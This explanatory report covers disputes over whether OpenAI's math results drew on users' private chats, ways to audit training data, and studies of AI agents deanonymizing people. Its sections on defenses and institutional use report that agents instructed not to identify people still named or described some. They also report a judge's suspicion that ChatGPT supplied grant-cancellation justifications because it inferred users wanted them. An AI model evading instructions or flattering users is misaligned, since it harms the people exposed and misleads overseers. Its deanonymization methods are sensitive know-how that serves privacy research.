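OpenAI maintains that its Navier–Stokes proof differs significantly from the pair's, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches appeared to be different. But OpenAI's proof followed a method similar to the pair's, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Buckmaster found OpenAI's choice of the forced version suspicious because hardly anyone else was working on it.

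The similarity could have an innocent explanation. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work was already known, the official problem statement includes forced versions, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Agents told to look for a forced blowup would very likely have found the published work on forcing.

Both sides agree that word of the pair's progress prompted OpenAI to start. A rumor can be very useful to a company with enough computers, and privacy settings don't stop rumors from spreading. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compares the situation with computer security, where hearing that a program has a flaw can be enough for someone to set agents looking for it.

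### Thom's question

Andreas Thom, a mathematician at the Technical University of Dresden, had asked OpenAI a similar question a month earlier. On August 1 the company announced that its Astra model had settled ten problems, one of them about groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set can approximate every finite part of it to any desired accuracy. For about 27 years nobody knew whether all groups were sofic, and Astra constructed one that is not.

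OpenAI acknowledged that the proof relied heavily on work by Thom and his colleague Gábor Kun, according to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026). That work was public, but for months Thom and a colleague in Dresden had also been discussing extensions of it with ChatGPT. Thom wrote to Bubeck and another OpenAI researcher, Mark Sellke, to ask whether those conversations had been part of the training data or accessible to the model as it reasoned. The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* quotes Sellke's answer: "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

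Thom objected publicly after seeing OpenAI's more cautious wording about Buckmaster and Alpöge. He thinks Sellke's answer can only have covered direct access to the chats, although Thom had also asked about training, and he calls the answer "plainly dishonest." But Sellke may have checked both points and answered briefly, or he may have thought only of access and meant no harm, and his answer gave Thom no way to tell which.

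Thom has two further reasons for suspicion. First, he switched off training on his account on June 29, but that does not affect earlier conversations. Second, he was surprised that the model took his route, because most specialists considered another approach, based on quantum games, more promising. The second reason is weak evidence, because a model can easily try an unfashionable published method. Thom does not claim to have proof, but he wants OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial. The company had not publicly replied by September 10, according to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026).

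### The medalists' letter, and what changed

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a joint declaration on mathematics and AI on September 11, which Tao (2026), one of the signatories, announced on Mastodon. According to Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, they see a "severe misalignment" between the goals of AI companies and those of their discipline, which aims at human understanding as well as answers. They also object that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to describe the new methods or cite earlier work, and that this raises serious questions of attribution and plagiarism.

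The declaration's complaint about credit would stand even if OpenAI had never accessed a user's chats, but both issues affect how openly mathematicians share their work. Mathematicians have traditionally given talks about unfinished work. Сизов (2026) points out in *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється* that they have a reason to keep quiet if a laboratory can spend millions of dollars to overtake anyone who mentions a promising route. Some may also stop using AI tools for their best ideas.

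OpenAI's visible responses that autumn gave users no new way to check. It withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech after researchers there criticized it. *Sam Altman to Infuriated Mathematicians* (Landymore, 2026) reports that at the end of October Altman acknowledged the disruption to mathematics but said the work must continue. Publishing the prompts behind OpenAI's results, as an advisory group of mathematicians had asked, would show what staff told a model to try, but not what the model had already learned.

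### Three ways a draft could help a model

Much of the confusion in both disputes comes from the word "use," which could mean that a company trains a model on a user's text, lets a model or an employee read the stored chats, or improves its models more generally with data about how people use them. Each of these practices leaves different evidence.

**Training on the text.** The company would train a model on the user's sessions, which might make the model more likely to propose the ideas in the draft. A passage that appears only once in the training text usually has little effect on the model, but Buckmaster and Alpöge put successive drafts into Codex for months, so the same ideas would have appeared many times.

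The best evidence of whether a model was trained on a draft would be the company's own records of the data used to train each version. Outsiders can run two weaker tests. They can try to make the model recite a distinctive passage, since researchers showed in 2021 that language models sometimes reproduce their training text word for word. They can also measure whether the model finds the draft more predictable than a similar text that it cannot have seen. Both tests need access to the model, and OpenAI had not released the one that solved Navier–Stokes. A negative result would not prove that the draft was left out of training, because a model can learn from a passage without being able to recite it.

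**Reading the stored chats.** An employee could open the chats, or the agents could retrieve them while working on the problem. This is the easiest of the three possibilities to investigate, because well-run systems record who opens a file and when, and the agents' messages show what they read. OpenAI also denies this one most firmly. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told reporters that no people or AI systems had searched user data to solve the problem, according to The Next Web. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on high-security computers without live access to the web.

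Brown also said that OpenAI's monitoring software used to run only on released products, not during evaluations. OpenAI says that monitoring was in place for the Navier–Stokes work, but the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than the logs. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the proof, and software could search all of them for the pair's notation or unpublished lemmas.

A company can use data from its users to improve its models generally. Suppose a mathematician working with Codex keeps rejecting one way of bounding a quantity and accepting another. The company removes the name, mixes this record with millions of others and trains its next model toward the kinds of steps that users accept. The new model may then be slightly more likely to try the second way, although it retains no sentence of the mathematician's draft. Whether OpenAI does exactly this is not public.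 Wu reports in *“We Don’t Train on Your Data” Is a Promise* that Chen has said OpenAI uses feedback and de-identified data to improve ChatGPT and Codex, and that every company with a language model does so. Willison complains that the companies do not explain what improving a model with somebody's data means.

To measure such an effect, OpenAI would have to train two versions of the model, one with the data and one without, and run both on the same problem many times. Willison estimates that the 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) that the agents produced on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, and ten attempts with each version would cost $130 million, not counting training. Running the model costs OpenAI less than the public price, but nobody is likely to run this experiment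 over one complaint.

A company can generally be reasonable in saying it "cannot rule out" that usage data went into training. A flat denial is credible only if the company can point to something simple, such as an account setting that excluded the data or a training cutoff that came before it.

Outsiders can't check what happened because all these records belong to the company. Wu argues that the Navier–Stokes dispute shows that a customer whose work was at stake could only ask the company and judge its answer, though it does not prove theft. De-identification makes checking harder. It protects users from curious employees by removing the link between a text and an account, but without that link the company itself may be unable to find one user's sessions in its training data. It also protects researchers less than most people because, as Thom points out, the text still contains their idea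 after their name is removed.

### Other people's manuscripts

Uploading a draft puts the author's work at risk, whether the author or a peer reviewer uploads it, and reviewers usually do so without asking.

Reviewers promise to keep manuscripts and grant applications confidential. In June 2023 the US National Institutes of Health barred grant reviewers from using generative AI to analyze applications or write critiques, saying that nobody can guarantee where such tools send or store the text. Elsevier, the largest scientific publisher, has told reviewers not to upload any part of a submitted manuscript to such tools, partly because this could breach the authors' confidentiality.

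These rules are hard to enforce, since a journal cannot see which tools a reviewer uses. More than a fifth of the ICML reviewers under a ban on language models admitted to breaking it. A ban may even make the exposure worse, because a reviewer who breaks it will probably use a personal account, where training is on by default, rather than one that a university pays for.

A journal could instead run the checker itself, under a contract that forbids training on the manuscripts, and give reviewers the output. AAAI's pilot came close to this by producing the AI reviews centrally. Authors would know which company has their manuscript and on what terms. But a single company could hold most of a field's unpublished papers for weeks at a time. In AAAI's case that would have been about 23,000 papers.

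### What publishers learn from reading

Since before researchers had chatbots, publishers' websites have recorded which articles visitors open, and often much more. The German Research Foundation warned in 2021 that academic publishers were turning into companies that collect and analyze data about researchers. In 2023 SPARC, an organization of research libraries, examined the privacy practices of Elsevier's ScienceDirect site and concluded that it tracked readers in ways that would be unthinkable in a physical library.

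The concern goes beyond advertising because Elsevier's parent company, RELX, also owns LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells databases about people to police and other government agencies. Common ownership does not show that Elsevier shares reading records with LexisNexis, but readers cannot check whether it does.

An AI fact-checker changes who can see which papers an author looks up. If the checker runs on the provider's computers and downloads the papers that a draft cites, the provider sees the whole list, while the publisher sees a visit from the provider and learns nothing about the author. If it runs on the author's own computer and uses the university's subscription, the publisher sees the list and the provider does not. To hide the list from both, the author has to work from copies already on disk.

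### What the safeguards cost

Opting out of training is free and does not make the answers worse. The setting works only from the day the user switches it on, as Thom's case shows, so a researcher should opt out before the first upload. Even then, the company still receives and stores the draft.

Contracts give researchers more protection with little or no loss of accuracy, because the customer uses the same models. The 2025 court order against OpenAI covered personal accounts, even those whose users had opted out, but not Enterprise, Edu or zero-retention customers. OpenAI had no stored data from zero-retention customers to hand over.

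Even zero retention has gaps. A customer has to apply for it, some functions may still store data to keep a task running, and the company keeps images flagged by its child-safety software so that staff can review them, according to Wu. If the model calls on another company's tool, that company's rules apply. A university that buys accounts for its staff gains some control over their chats, which may be a problem for someone checking evidence against the university. A contract lets the customer sue after a breach, but that is little help if the customer cannot find out that one has happened.

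An author can also send the checker less, for example by asking about one lemma without saying what it is for, or by having only the reference list checked. The checker then cannot find errors that depend on parts it does not see, such as a number on page 3 that contradicts a table on page 20.

**Running an open-weight model locally** lets a researcher check a draft without sending it to an outside company. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, and Wu recommends using one for confidential work. Open-weight models are less accurate, though how much less depends on the task. They did badly on Yao and colleagues' solar-cell papers, but groups made up mostly of them did well in Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's test on policy papers. The strongest open models also need far more memory than an ordinary laptop has, so many researchers would have to use a weaker one or share a university's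 machines.

Running a model locally can still expose a researcher's data. If the model searches the web, its queries go to a search engine. Reference checks can avoid this because organizations such as Crossref, which registers scholarly publications, let anyone download their records in bulk, so software can look up every title offline. The downloaded programs may also send data out. The laptop can be lost or stolen, and it may be copying everything to a cloud backup its owner has forgotten. Wu admits that a well-run company may protect a draft better than its author does.

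The choice comes down to comparing two losses. An author should keep the draft at home if

chance of a leak × harm from a leak > share of drafts with a major error × extra recall of the better checker × harm from an error

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quarter of drafts contain a major error, and that a company's model finds 80 percent of them while a local one finds 50 percent. Using the company's model would then prevent a major error in an additional 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5 percent of drafts. If losing the credit for a discovery would hurt the author 20 times as much as publishing an error, the local model is the better choice once the chance of a leak exceeds 0.075 ÷ 20, or about one in 270. For most papers the chance is probably far lower, since no company is racing to publish them. For a nearly finished proof of a famous conjecture, it could well be higher, and the harm would also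 be much greater.

Authors can also combine the two. A local model can catch the simple mistakes first. A stronger model under a no-retention contract can then check the parts that remain doubtful, or the whole paper on the day they post it, when little in it is still confidential.

### An audit that both sides could accept

The Next Web says it would help most in Buckmaster's case if OpenAI released its agents' logs and someone established what kind of accounts the pair had and whether the rules for those accounts let OpenAI train on their sessions. The pair could supply the account details themselves. Thom asks for much the same information, along with a definition of de-identified usage data.

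OpenAI may not want to publish its training data or its agents' messages, and users would not want their chats published with them. An independent auditor could examine the data and messages in confidence. The users would consent to a search and hand over their dated drafts. The auditor would check the users' account settings, the records of who opened their chats, and the agents' messages from before September 7. Software would then search the training data for passages from the drafts, including reworded ones.

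The search would work even if OpenAI had removed every name, because a user who keeps a copy of a draft can find it by its content. A mathematician's text is distinctive enough to make this easy, which is also why de-identification protects mathematicians poorly. In 2024 OpenAI set a precedent for outside access when it allowed lawyers for the New York Times to search its training data for the newspaper's articles, on machines that OpenAI controlled.

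If the auditor found no trace in any of these places, it would be very unlikely that OpenAI had trained on the text or that anyone had read the chats. The model could still have improved from usage data in general, but the auditor could narrow that possibility by reporting what kinds of data OpenAI collects, from which accounts and up to what date. If the drafts did turn up in the training data, the next question would be whether they had made any difference. Training the model with and without them might answer it, but only the company could afford to do that.

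Companies could also make future disputes easier to settle. A provider could store a fingerprint of every passage it takes from users for training. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the text that nobody can turn back into the text. A researcher could then submit a draft from their own account and learn whether any part of it had been taken. Slightly reworded passages would escape an exact match, so finding no match would not prove that nothing was taken, but the researcher would still have more information than Thom received.

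## What a model can find out about a person

People who use a checker can also learn about others, including those who have tried to stay anonymous. An agent reads a text, searches for people who might have written it and compares each candidate with the details in the text.

### Ruling out the wrong people

Suppose someone writing under a made-up name mentions being a pharmacist in a city of 500,000. If one resident in 1,000 is a pharmacist, 500 people fit, and a random guess among them would be wrong 499 times out of 500. If the writer also keeps bees, as perhaps one person in 500 does, only about one pharmacist is left. An investigator still has to find out which of the 500 keeps bees, then check the writer's other posts for anything that rules that person out, such as complaints about a long commute when the beekeeper lives above the pharmacy.

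A few ordinary facts are often enough to identify a person. Latanya Sweeney calculated in 2000 that ZIP code, sex and birth date would identify about 87 percent of Americans. Methods built on this idea needed structured data, but people post in ordinary prose. In 2023 Staab and colleagues showed that language models can infer traits such as location, occupation and income from such posts, as Lermen and colleagues recount. Investigators could now get the clues without reading the posts themselves, but they still had to find the candidates and eliminate the wrong ones.

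### Tests on accounts with known owners

Lermen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do the whole job of identifying the person behind an account. So that they could check the answers, they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model removed the links, names and other details that directly identified them, and an agent with web access then tried to work out who each user was. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest (67 percent recall and 90 percent precision).

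Results on Reddit varied with what people wrote about. Of 25 academics, the agent named 13 correctly and five wrongly. It named a smaller share of the 36 people who had asked for career advice, nine correctly and one wrongly, probably because their posts seldom mentioned a particular employer or project.

In a larger experiment, the team looked for the same person in two sets of accounts. They matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts and found 54 percent of the owners at 90 percent precision. They also split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later half, a year apart, and found 67 percent of the matching halves among 10,000. An older method, adapted from an attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings with public film reviews, found less than half a percent of the matches in either test.

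Part of that gap comes from the kind of data. The older method works on tables, and in these tests it had only what software could extract from people's posts. It does much better on film ratings. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) returned to the Netflix data and found that a classical method recovered 56.0 percent of identities from very few ratings, while agents recovered 79.2 percent. The larger change is that models can work with ordinary prose.

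Much of the success comes from verification. In the LinkedIn test, Lermen and colleagues required 99 percent of the names to be right. Under that requirement, software that chose the most similar profile found 4.4 percent of the owners, while models that compared the leading candidates and could reject them all found 45.1 percent.

The team did not publish the agent, its exact prompts or the processed data. It also tested no truly pseudonymous accounts on either site. Its test accounts were easier to identify, because people who link an account to their real name have little reason to be careful there. People who write more are also easier to identify. In a third test, of film discussions only, the team found 3 percent of the people who had mentioned a single film in both sets of posts, and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

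### Ten thousand accounts

If the agent did as well on 10,000 accounts whose owners can all be found as it did on Hacker News, it would name 6,700 people correctly. At 90 percent precision, it would give 6,700 ÷ 0.9 = 7,444 names, about 744 of them wrong. At $1 to $4 an account, the search would cost $10,000 to $40,000, or about $1.50 to $6 for each correct name.

On a real site, many owners have left nothing under their real name that an agent could match. The agent cannot name these people correctly, but it can still name somebody else. If f is the share of accounts with a findable owner,

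precision = (f × recall) ÷ (f × recall + f × wrong names among findable accounts + (1 − f) × wrong names among the others)

where each kind of wrong name is a share of its own group. The correct names shrink with f, while the wrong ones do not.

Nobody has measured how often the agent names the wrong person when the right one can't be found. One guess is its overall rate in the test, where it gave a wrong name for 25 of 338 accounts, or 7.4 percent. A higher guess is 22.5 percent, which is those 25 as a share of the 111 accounts whose owners it failed to identify.

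| Findable owners among 10,000 accounts | Named correctly | Precision if 7.4% of the others get a wrong name | Precision if 22.5% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,700 | 90% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 3,350 | 82% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 670 | 47% | 24% |
| 100 | 67 | 8% | 3% |

Someone running the search can reduce false matches by accepting only the names the software is surest of. Lermen and colleagues estimate that, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, one of their methods could find about 9 percent of the people who could be found, with 90 percent of its matches correct.

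The data are too limited to support that estimate. Among a million accounts, 100 would have a match, and the method would find nine of them. For the estimate to hold, it could wrongly name only one of the other 999,900 accounts. The team tested it on about 5,000 accounts without a match. Even if it named none of them, its true error rate could be as high as six in 10,000 by the usual statistical standards, which would produce about 600 wrong names along with the nine right ones.

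These problems affect a search through a whole site but hardly affect someone who already has a short list. If a supervisor suspects that one of ten students wrote a critical post, the right person is probably on the list and there are only nine others to rule out. In the LinkedIn test, recall was 90 percent with a pool of ten candidates and 55 percent with a pool of 89,000. The people most at risk may therefore be those who write anonymously about a small group they belong to.

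### People who gave interviews for research

Researchers often publish interviews with the names removed, so that others can check their conclusions or reuse the material. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI had asked professionals how they use AI. The company had removed some identifying details.

*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examines the 125 interviews in which the AI interviewer asked scientists to describe a recent project. Such a description comes close to identifying a scientist, because few people have worked on the project and the resulting paper names them. Of the 24 interviews that mentioned published work, Li matched six to specific publications, each in about four minutes and for less than 50 cents. Some of these publications were theses or dissertations, which have only one author. Li told Northeastern Global News (2026)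 that she "got some initial positive results within one day."

Later attempts identified more people. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the scientists, and it named 11. The team rejected two names that contradicted the transcript and judged the other nine correct. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, went through all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. These counts rest on the researchers' own judgment, since nobody has asked the participants whether the matches are correct.

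Being identified could hurt some participants. According to Li, they criticized colleagues, doubted their own technical skills and described uses of AI that a journal or an employer might forbid. The number at risk may also grow, because one scientist seemed to be describing a paper still under review, which an agent could match to the description once it was published.

Anthropic answered that the participants had agreed to the public release of their transcripts and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard." But in the interviews with the general workforce, the AI interviewer had reassured people that what they said "won't be personally attributed" to them. Anthropic did not attribute any statements to individuals, so it kept that promise, though a participant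 could reasonably have taken it to mean that nobody would be able to link their statements to them.

Because the real interviews come without names to check guesses against, Wen and Li made their own test. They found 822 people who had introduced themselves in public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit. They then had a model write an invented interview for each person, based on facts from web pages that person had linked to. Judges could not tell the invented interviews from real ones. The five best setups each identified 47 to 48 percent of the people.

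That is about 14 times the 3.4 percent for the real interviews. The difference is due partly to stronger models and partly to the choice of people, because someone who invites questions from strangers usually has a lot of personal information online. Neither figure is an estimate for ordinary interview participants.

The test is more useful for showing where agents fail. When the right person's name appeared in the search results, the agents identified that person in 91 percent of cases. But even the best setup's results included the name for only 53 percent of the interviews. For these newer models, ruling out the wrong people is apparently now the easier half of the job, at least when the right person is in the results, and most people are protected because a search does not find them.

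Turning off search does not remove the risk either. Three open-weight models identified 15 to 28 percent of the people without search, evidently because those people appeared in their training text.

### Reviewers and authors

In double-blind peer review, authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. This is meant to keep an author's reputation from swaying the verdict and to let a junior reviewer criticize a powerful author without fear.

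A leak in 2025 gave some idea of what happens when this protection fails. On November 27, ICLR (2025) learned of a bug in the conference's review website. The site fixed it within about an hour, but data on 10,000 submissions was already circulating, and ICLR began to receive reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment that pressured reviewers to change their scores. The leak had nothing to do with AI, but it raises the question of whether models could reveal reviewers' names without a bug.

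Zhang and Zhang (2026) tried to link anonymous reviews by the same person in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL. They collected 147,367 reviews from three years of ICLR. Nine volunteers picked a total of 25 reviews they had written, and the system searched thousands of others for more of their work. It placed another review by the same volunteer among its first five suggestions in 28 percent of cases and among its first 20 in 44 percent, compared with about 0.1 percent for random guessing. With only 25 cases, the true rate for 20 suggestions could be anywhere from about 27 to 63 percent. Linking two anonymous reviews doesn't identify the reviewer, but if one review reveals who wrote it, the linked reviews may be traced to the same person.

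In a separate test on 24,095 machine-learning papers, the system suggested at least one paper that shared an author with the target in 92 percent of cases. Success was easier because every author had at least ten papers in the collection and one shared co-author was enough. Research groups also tend to keep writing about the same subject, so the system may have matched papers more by topic than by writing style, which it was told to compare.

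Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, tested whether models could identify a paper's author when the topic was less of a clue. They gave models the paper's title and abstract and five names, one of them an author and the other four researchers who work on similar subjects. The better model ranked the author first 42 percent of the time, about twice the 20 percent expected from random guessing. Twenty graduate researchers were right 11 percent of the time, which the paper presents as a nearly fourfold gap, but they are a poor baseline because they did worse than chance. Gloire and Mitra say that models narrow the field but do not reliably identify the author.

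Both models finished training in 2023, so current ones would probably do better. In fields where authors post their papers online before review, though, a reviewer can often find their names by searching for the title, so AI adds little.

Reviewers have more to lose, because they don't publish the text of the review under their own name. But many conferences now require authors to review, so a reviewer's own paper is often among the submissions. In *ECHO*, Wang and Luo (2026) tried to match reviews to their writers' papers. They took 298 signed reviews from one publisher, removed the signatures, and for each review ranked the papers its writer might have submitted, typically about 414. The reviewer's own paper came first in 34.6 percent of cases with an inexpensive model and 56.4 percent with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compared with 0.5 percent by chance. GPT-6 Astra cost about 50 cents a review.

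Finding the right paper was again harder than recognizing it. Cheaper software first cut the 414 papers to 20, and the right one was among them in only 67 percent of cases. When it was, Astra ranked it first about five times in six.

Some reviewers might have a model reword their reviews to hide their identity. In the test with the inexpensive model, heavy rewording lowered the share of reviews for which the true reviewer ranked first from 34.6 to 20.5 percent. Rewording changes a reviewer's style but keeps the methods they ask about and the comparisons they insist on, which reflect what they know from their own work.

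Wang and Luo point out that a conference may have thousands of submissions instead of 414, and that authors there usually answer reviews as a team, which blurs each person's style. Every reviewer in the test also had a paper in the pool. If a reviewer had submitted nothing, the method would always point to the wrong people, and an angry author might act on that. A conference can prevent such matching during the review period by keeping either the reviews or the papers private until it has made its decisions.

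### What the defenses can do

Lermen and colleagues consider limits on data access the most effective measure in the short term. A website can cap how much a program may download, detect automated copying and stop offering its archives in bulk. These limits make it harder to match accounts across two whole sites, but an agent can still read a single target's posts page by page like any visitor. They also can't recall existing copies, such as the public archives from which the team took its Reddit data, and they hinder people who study online behavior for good reasons.

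Models are inconsistent about refusing to identify people. Wen and Li instructed their agents not to identify anyone, then tested them on 143 interviews whose subjects at least one setup had identified before. Average accuracy fell from 75 to 22 percent. Some setups stopped completely, but another still named 58 percent of the people. Of the answers that withheld the name, 37 percent came from agents that had already found it in their searches, and more than half still described the person in detail, such as by occupation and institution, so a reader could finish the search by hand. In the peer review test, Claude Opus 5.5 declined 9 percent of the comparisons.

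People who run open-weight models themselves can get around refusals, and two of the five best setups in Wen and Li's test used such models. Refusals are still useful, because a jealous former partner is more likely to ask an ordinary chatbot than to set up a model, and may give up after the first refusal.

Researchers can also publish less of an interview, usually by running software that masks names, places and dates. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) compared this practice with stronger methods on 53 of the Anthropic interviews that agents had already matched to a person or a small group. The paper's own method, AURA, uses a model to find details that could identify someone, including ones that are not names, and rewrite only those passages. The table shows how many interviews three different agents could still match and the share of useful information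 that survived, which the team measured by pairing facts about the speaker with what the speaker had said.

| Treatment of the text | Interviews still matched, of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names, places and dates | 26–40 | 96% |
| One simple request to a model to anonymize | 11–18 | 87% |
| Earlier method of repeated rewriting by a model | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA, fullest version | 0–7 | 72–76% |
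| Random word replacement, strongest setting | 0 | 0% |

AURA removes most of the risk but loses about a quarter of the information, a good tradeoff for many studies. Li and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee protection against future models. This is especially important because copied transcripts cannot be withdrawn, and an agent in 2030 will be able to try again on the same text.

Another option is to replace true details with false ones. Wen and Li found that this halved average accuracy, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

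Both approaches make checking harder. If a paper quotes an interview and the published transcript has different words, a checker will report a mismatch, and it can't tell a change made to protect the interviewee from an invented quotation. An archive could instead keep the original transcripts, run the checker itself and release only the verdicts. Wen and Li plan something similar for their invented interviews, which they have not published because they are based on real people.

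Rewriting has been even less effective at hiding who wrote prompts sent to AI companies. Some services hide a user's identity from the company but pass on the text of the prompt. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tested whether the company could still identify who wrote such prompts, and found that several rewriting tools made a negligible difference.

Data protection law puts duties on whoever holds or searches the data. Under the GDPR, information is anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, time and technology available. If identification takes four minutes and 50 cents, a dataset that was anonymous when a university published it may now be personal data, and the university may have duties toward the people in it. The US rule on health records is less flexible. It lets a hospital treat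 records as de-identified after removing 18 listed kinds of identifier, which don't include an unusual job or hobby, provided the hospital doesn't know that the remaining information could identify someone.

The law is most effective against companies and institutions, which have something to lose. It does less to restrain individuals, because the GDPR does not cover purely personal activities and people seldom find out that a stranger has searched for them, so they don't know to complain.

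### Measuring the risk to ordinary people

The people in these tests were mostly chosen because their identities could be confirmed. It would be better to ask a random sample of a site's users to take part. The agent would either name each volunteer or decline to, and the volunteers would report only whether it was right. They could run the test on their own computers with an open-weight model, so that nobody else would learn the answer. The volunteers would still underrepresent people with the most to hide, who would be the least likely to join.

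The sample would have to be large enough to measure how often the agent names the wrong person. If it named nobody wrongly among 3,000 volunteers who had no findable trace online, its error rate would almost certainly be below 0.1 percent. In the example of 10,000 accounts with 100 findable owners, it would then give at most ten wrong names for 67 correct ones. If it named 30 of the 3,000 wrongly, about 100 innocent people would be named alongside those 67, and anyone acting on the names would be wrong more often than right.

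Anthropic could help settle the interview results by asking participants whether the matches are correct, if it can still reach them.

None of these studies documents a case of someone using an AI agent to identify a stranger and then harming them. Such cases may be rare, or victims may not know how someone found them. AI companies could publish the number of accounts they close for trying to identify private individuals, and police and victim support groups could ask how an offender learned a victim's name. Models running on private computers leave no record with a company, so any count would be a minimum.

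## When institutions turn the checker on people

An institution that runs a checker usually already knows whose work it is reading. It can also act on the result by rejecting a paper, withdrawing a grant, dismissing an employee or revoking a visa. The person affected often cannot see what the institution asked the model, and may not know that it used one.

### An audit of one person's work

Kaurov and Oreskes listed who might audit the whole literature. Auditing one person is far cheaper. At YesNoError's reported 30 cents a paper, checking all 60 papers by an established researcher would cost $18.

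Such an audit will nearly always find something. Suppose all 60 papers are sound and the checker wrongly flags 5 percent of sound papers. The chance of at least one false flag is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95 percent

and the average number is three. Even if the checker wrongly flags only 1 percent, the chance is 45 percent. A university that audits only the professor who has complained about it will probably end up with a list of flags, and the list means little unless the university runs the same check on comparable colleagues.

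In January 2024 the investor Bill Ackman, who had campaigned against Harvard's president, announced that he would have the work of all MIT professors checked for plagiarism. Business Insider had just reported plagiarism in his wife's dissertation. Ackman argued that AI made such reviews possible and that a search for missing quotation marks would find some in anyone's collected writing. If he is right, someone who wants to discredit a particular professor can use AI to find evidence in that professor's work.

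### Grants sorted by ChatGPT

In April 2025 the US government canceled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants worth over $100 million. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), the federal judge's ruling on the cancellations, describes how officials chose which grants to cancel.

President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated Biden-era grants by how strongly they involved DEI or related subjects. In March two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, took over the review. Neither had experience with grants or the humanities. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal," "gay" and "melting pot" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants."

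He then gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant that the staff had rated as unrelated to DEI and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a yes or no and a reason in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes, a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs, and a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses, because the writings shed light on Jewish thought. Later models would probably handle the plastics example better, but the question was faulty. Almost any work of history relates "at all" to some group of people, and without a definition nobody could say which answers were wrong.

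A more accurate model would probably have saved few grants. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants to cancel and spared only about 40, or 3 percent, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. So ChatGPT's answers can't have decided much, but they gave officials a justification to write beside each title. McMahon suspects that the model supplied these justifications because it inferred that the users wanted them.

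Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated reason for cancellation showed no connection to DEI. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. The cancellation letters carried McDonald's name, but DOGE staff had typed the signature, and nobody had told him about the use of ChatGPT.

The government argued that it had lawfully carried out the president's orders and reduced spending. In May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. She also ruled that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She permanently blocked the government from enforcing them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. The government may not spend the money on anything else, according to Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement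 of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), but it does not have to pay the grants immediately, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*.

The ruling came 13 months after the letters. By then some scholars had taken leave from teaching because their grants required it, and one had lost a fellowship that depended on the money. The ruling does not settle whether an agency with proper authority may screen grants with AI, since officials who made the same choices by hand would have broken the same rules.

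### Visa holders' posts

In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, looking for apparent supporters of Hamas and other groups the United States lists as terrorist organizations. In June the department told student visa applicants to make their profiles public. In August it said it was reviewing all 55 million US visa holders for possible violations.

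At that scale, a tool that wrongly flagged only one person in 10,000 would flag 5,500 people. The department is not known to have published any error rate.

In the best-known cases, people did much of the work. At a trial in July 2025, a Homeland Security official testified that analysts had gone through more than 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that lists students and professors it accuses of hating Israel. The analysts wrote about 200 reports. That September, William Young, a federal judge in Boston, ruled that targeting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian speech violated the First Amendment. At the prices in Lermen and colleagues' experiments, an AI agent could go through 5,000 names for at most $20,000.

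### The dispute over Claude

Governments often buy AI from private companies, which can try to limit its use by contract. Anthropic tried this with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the defense department. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

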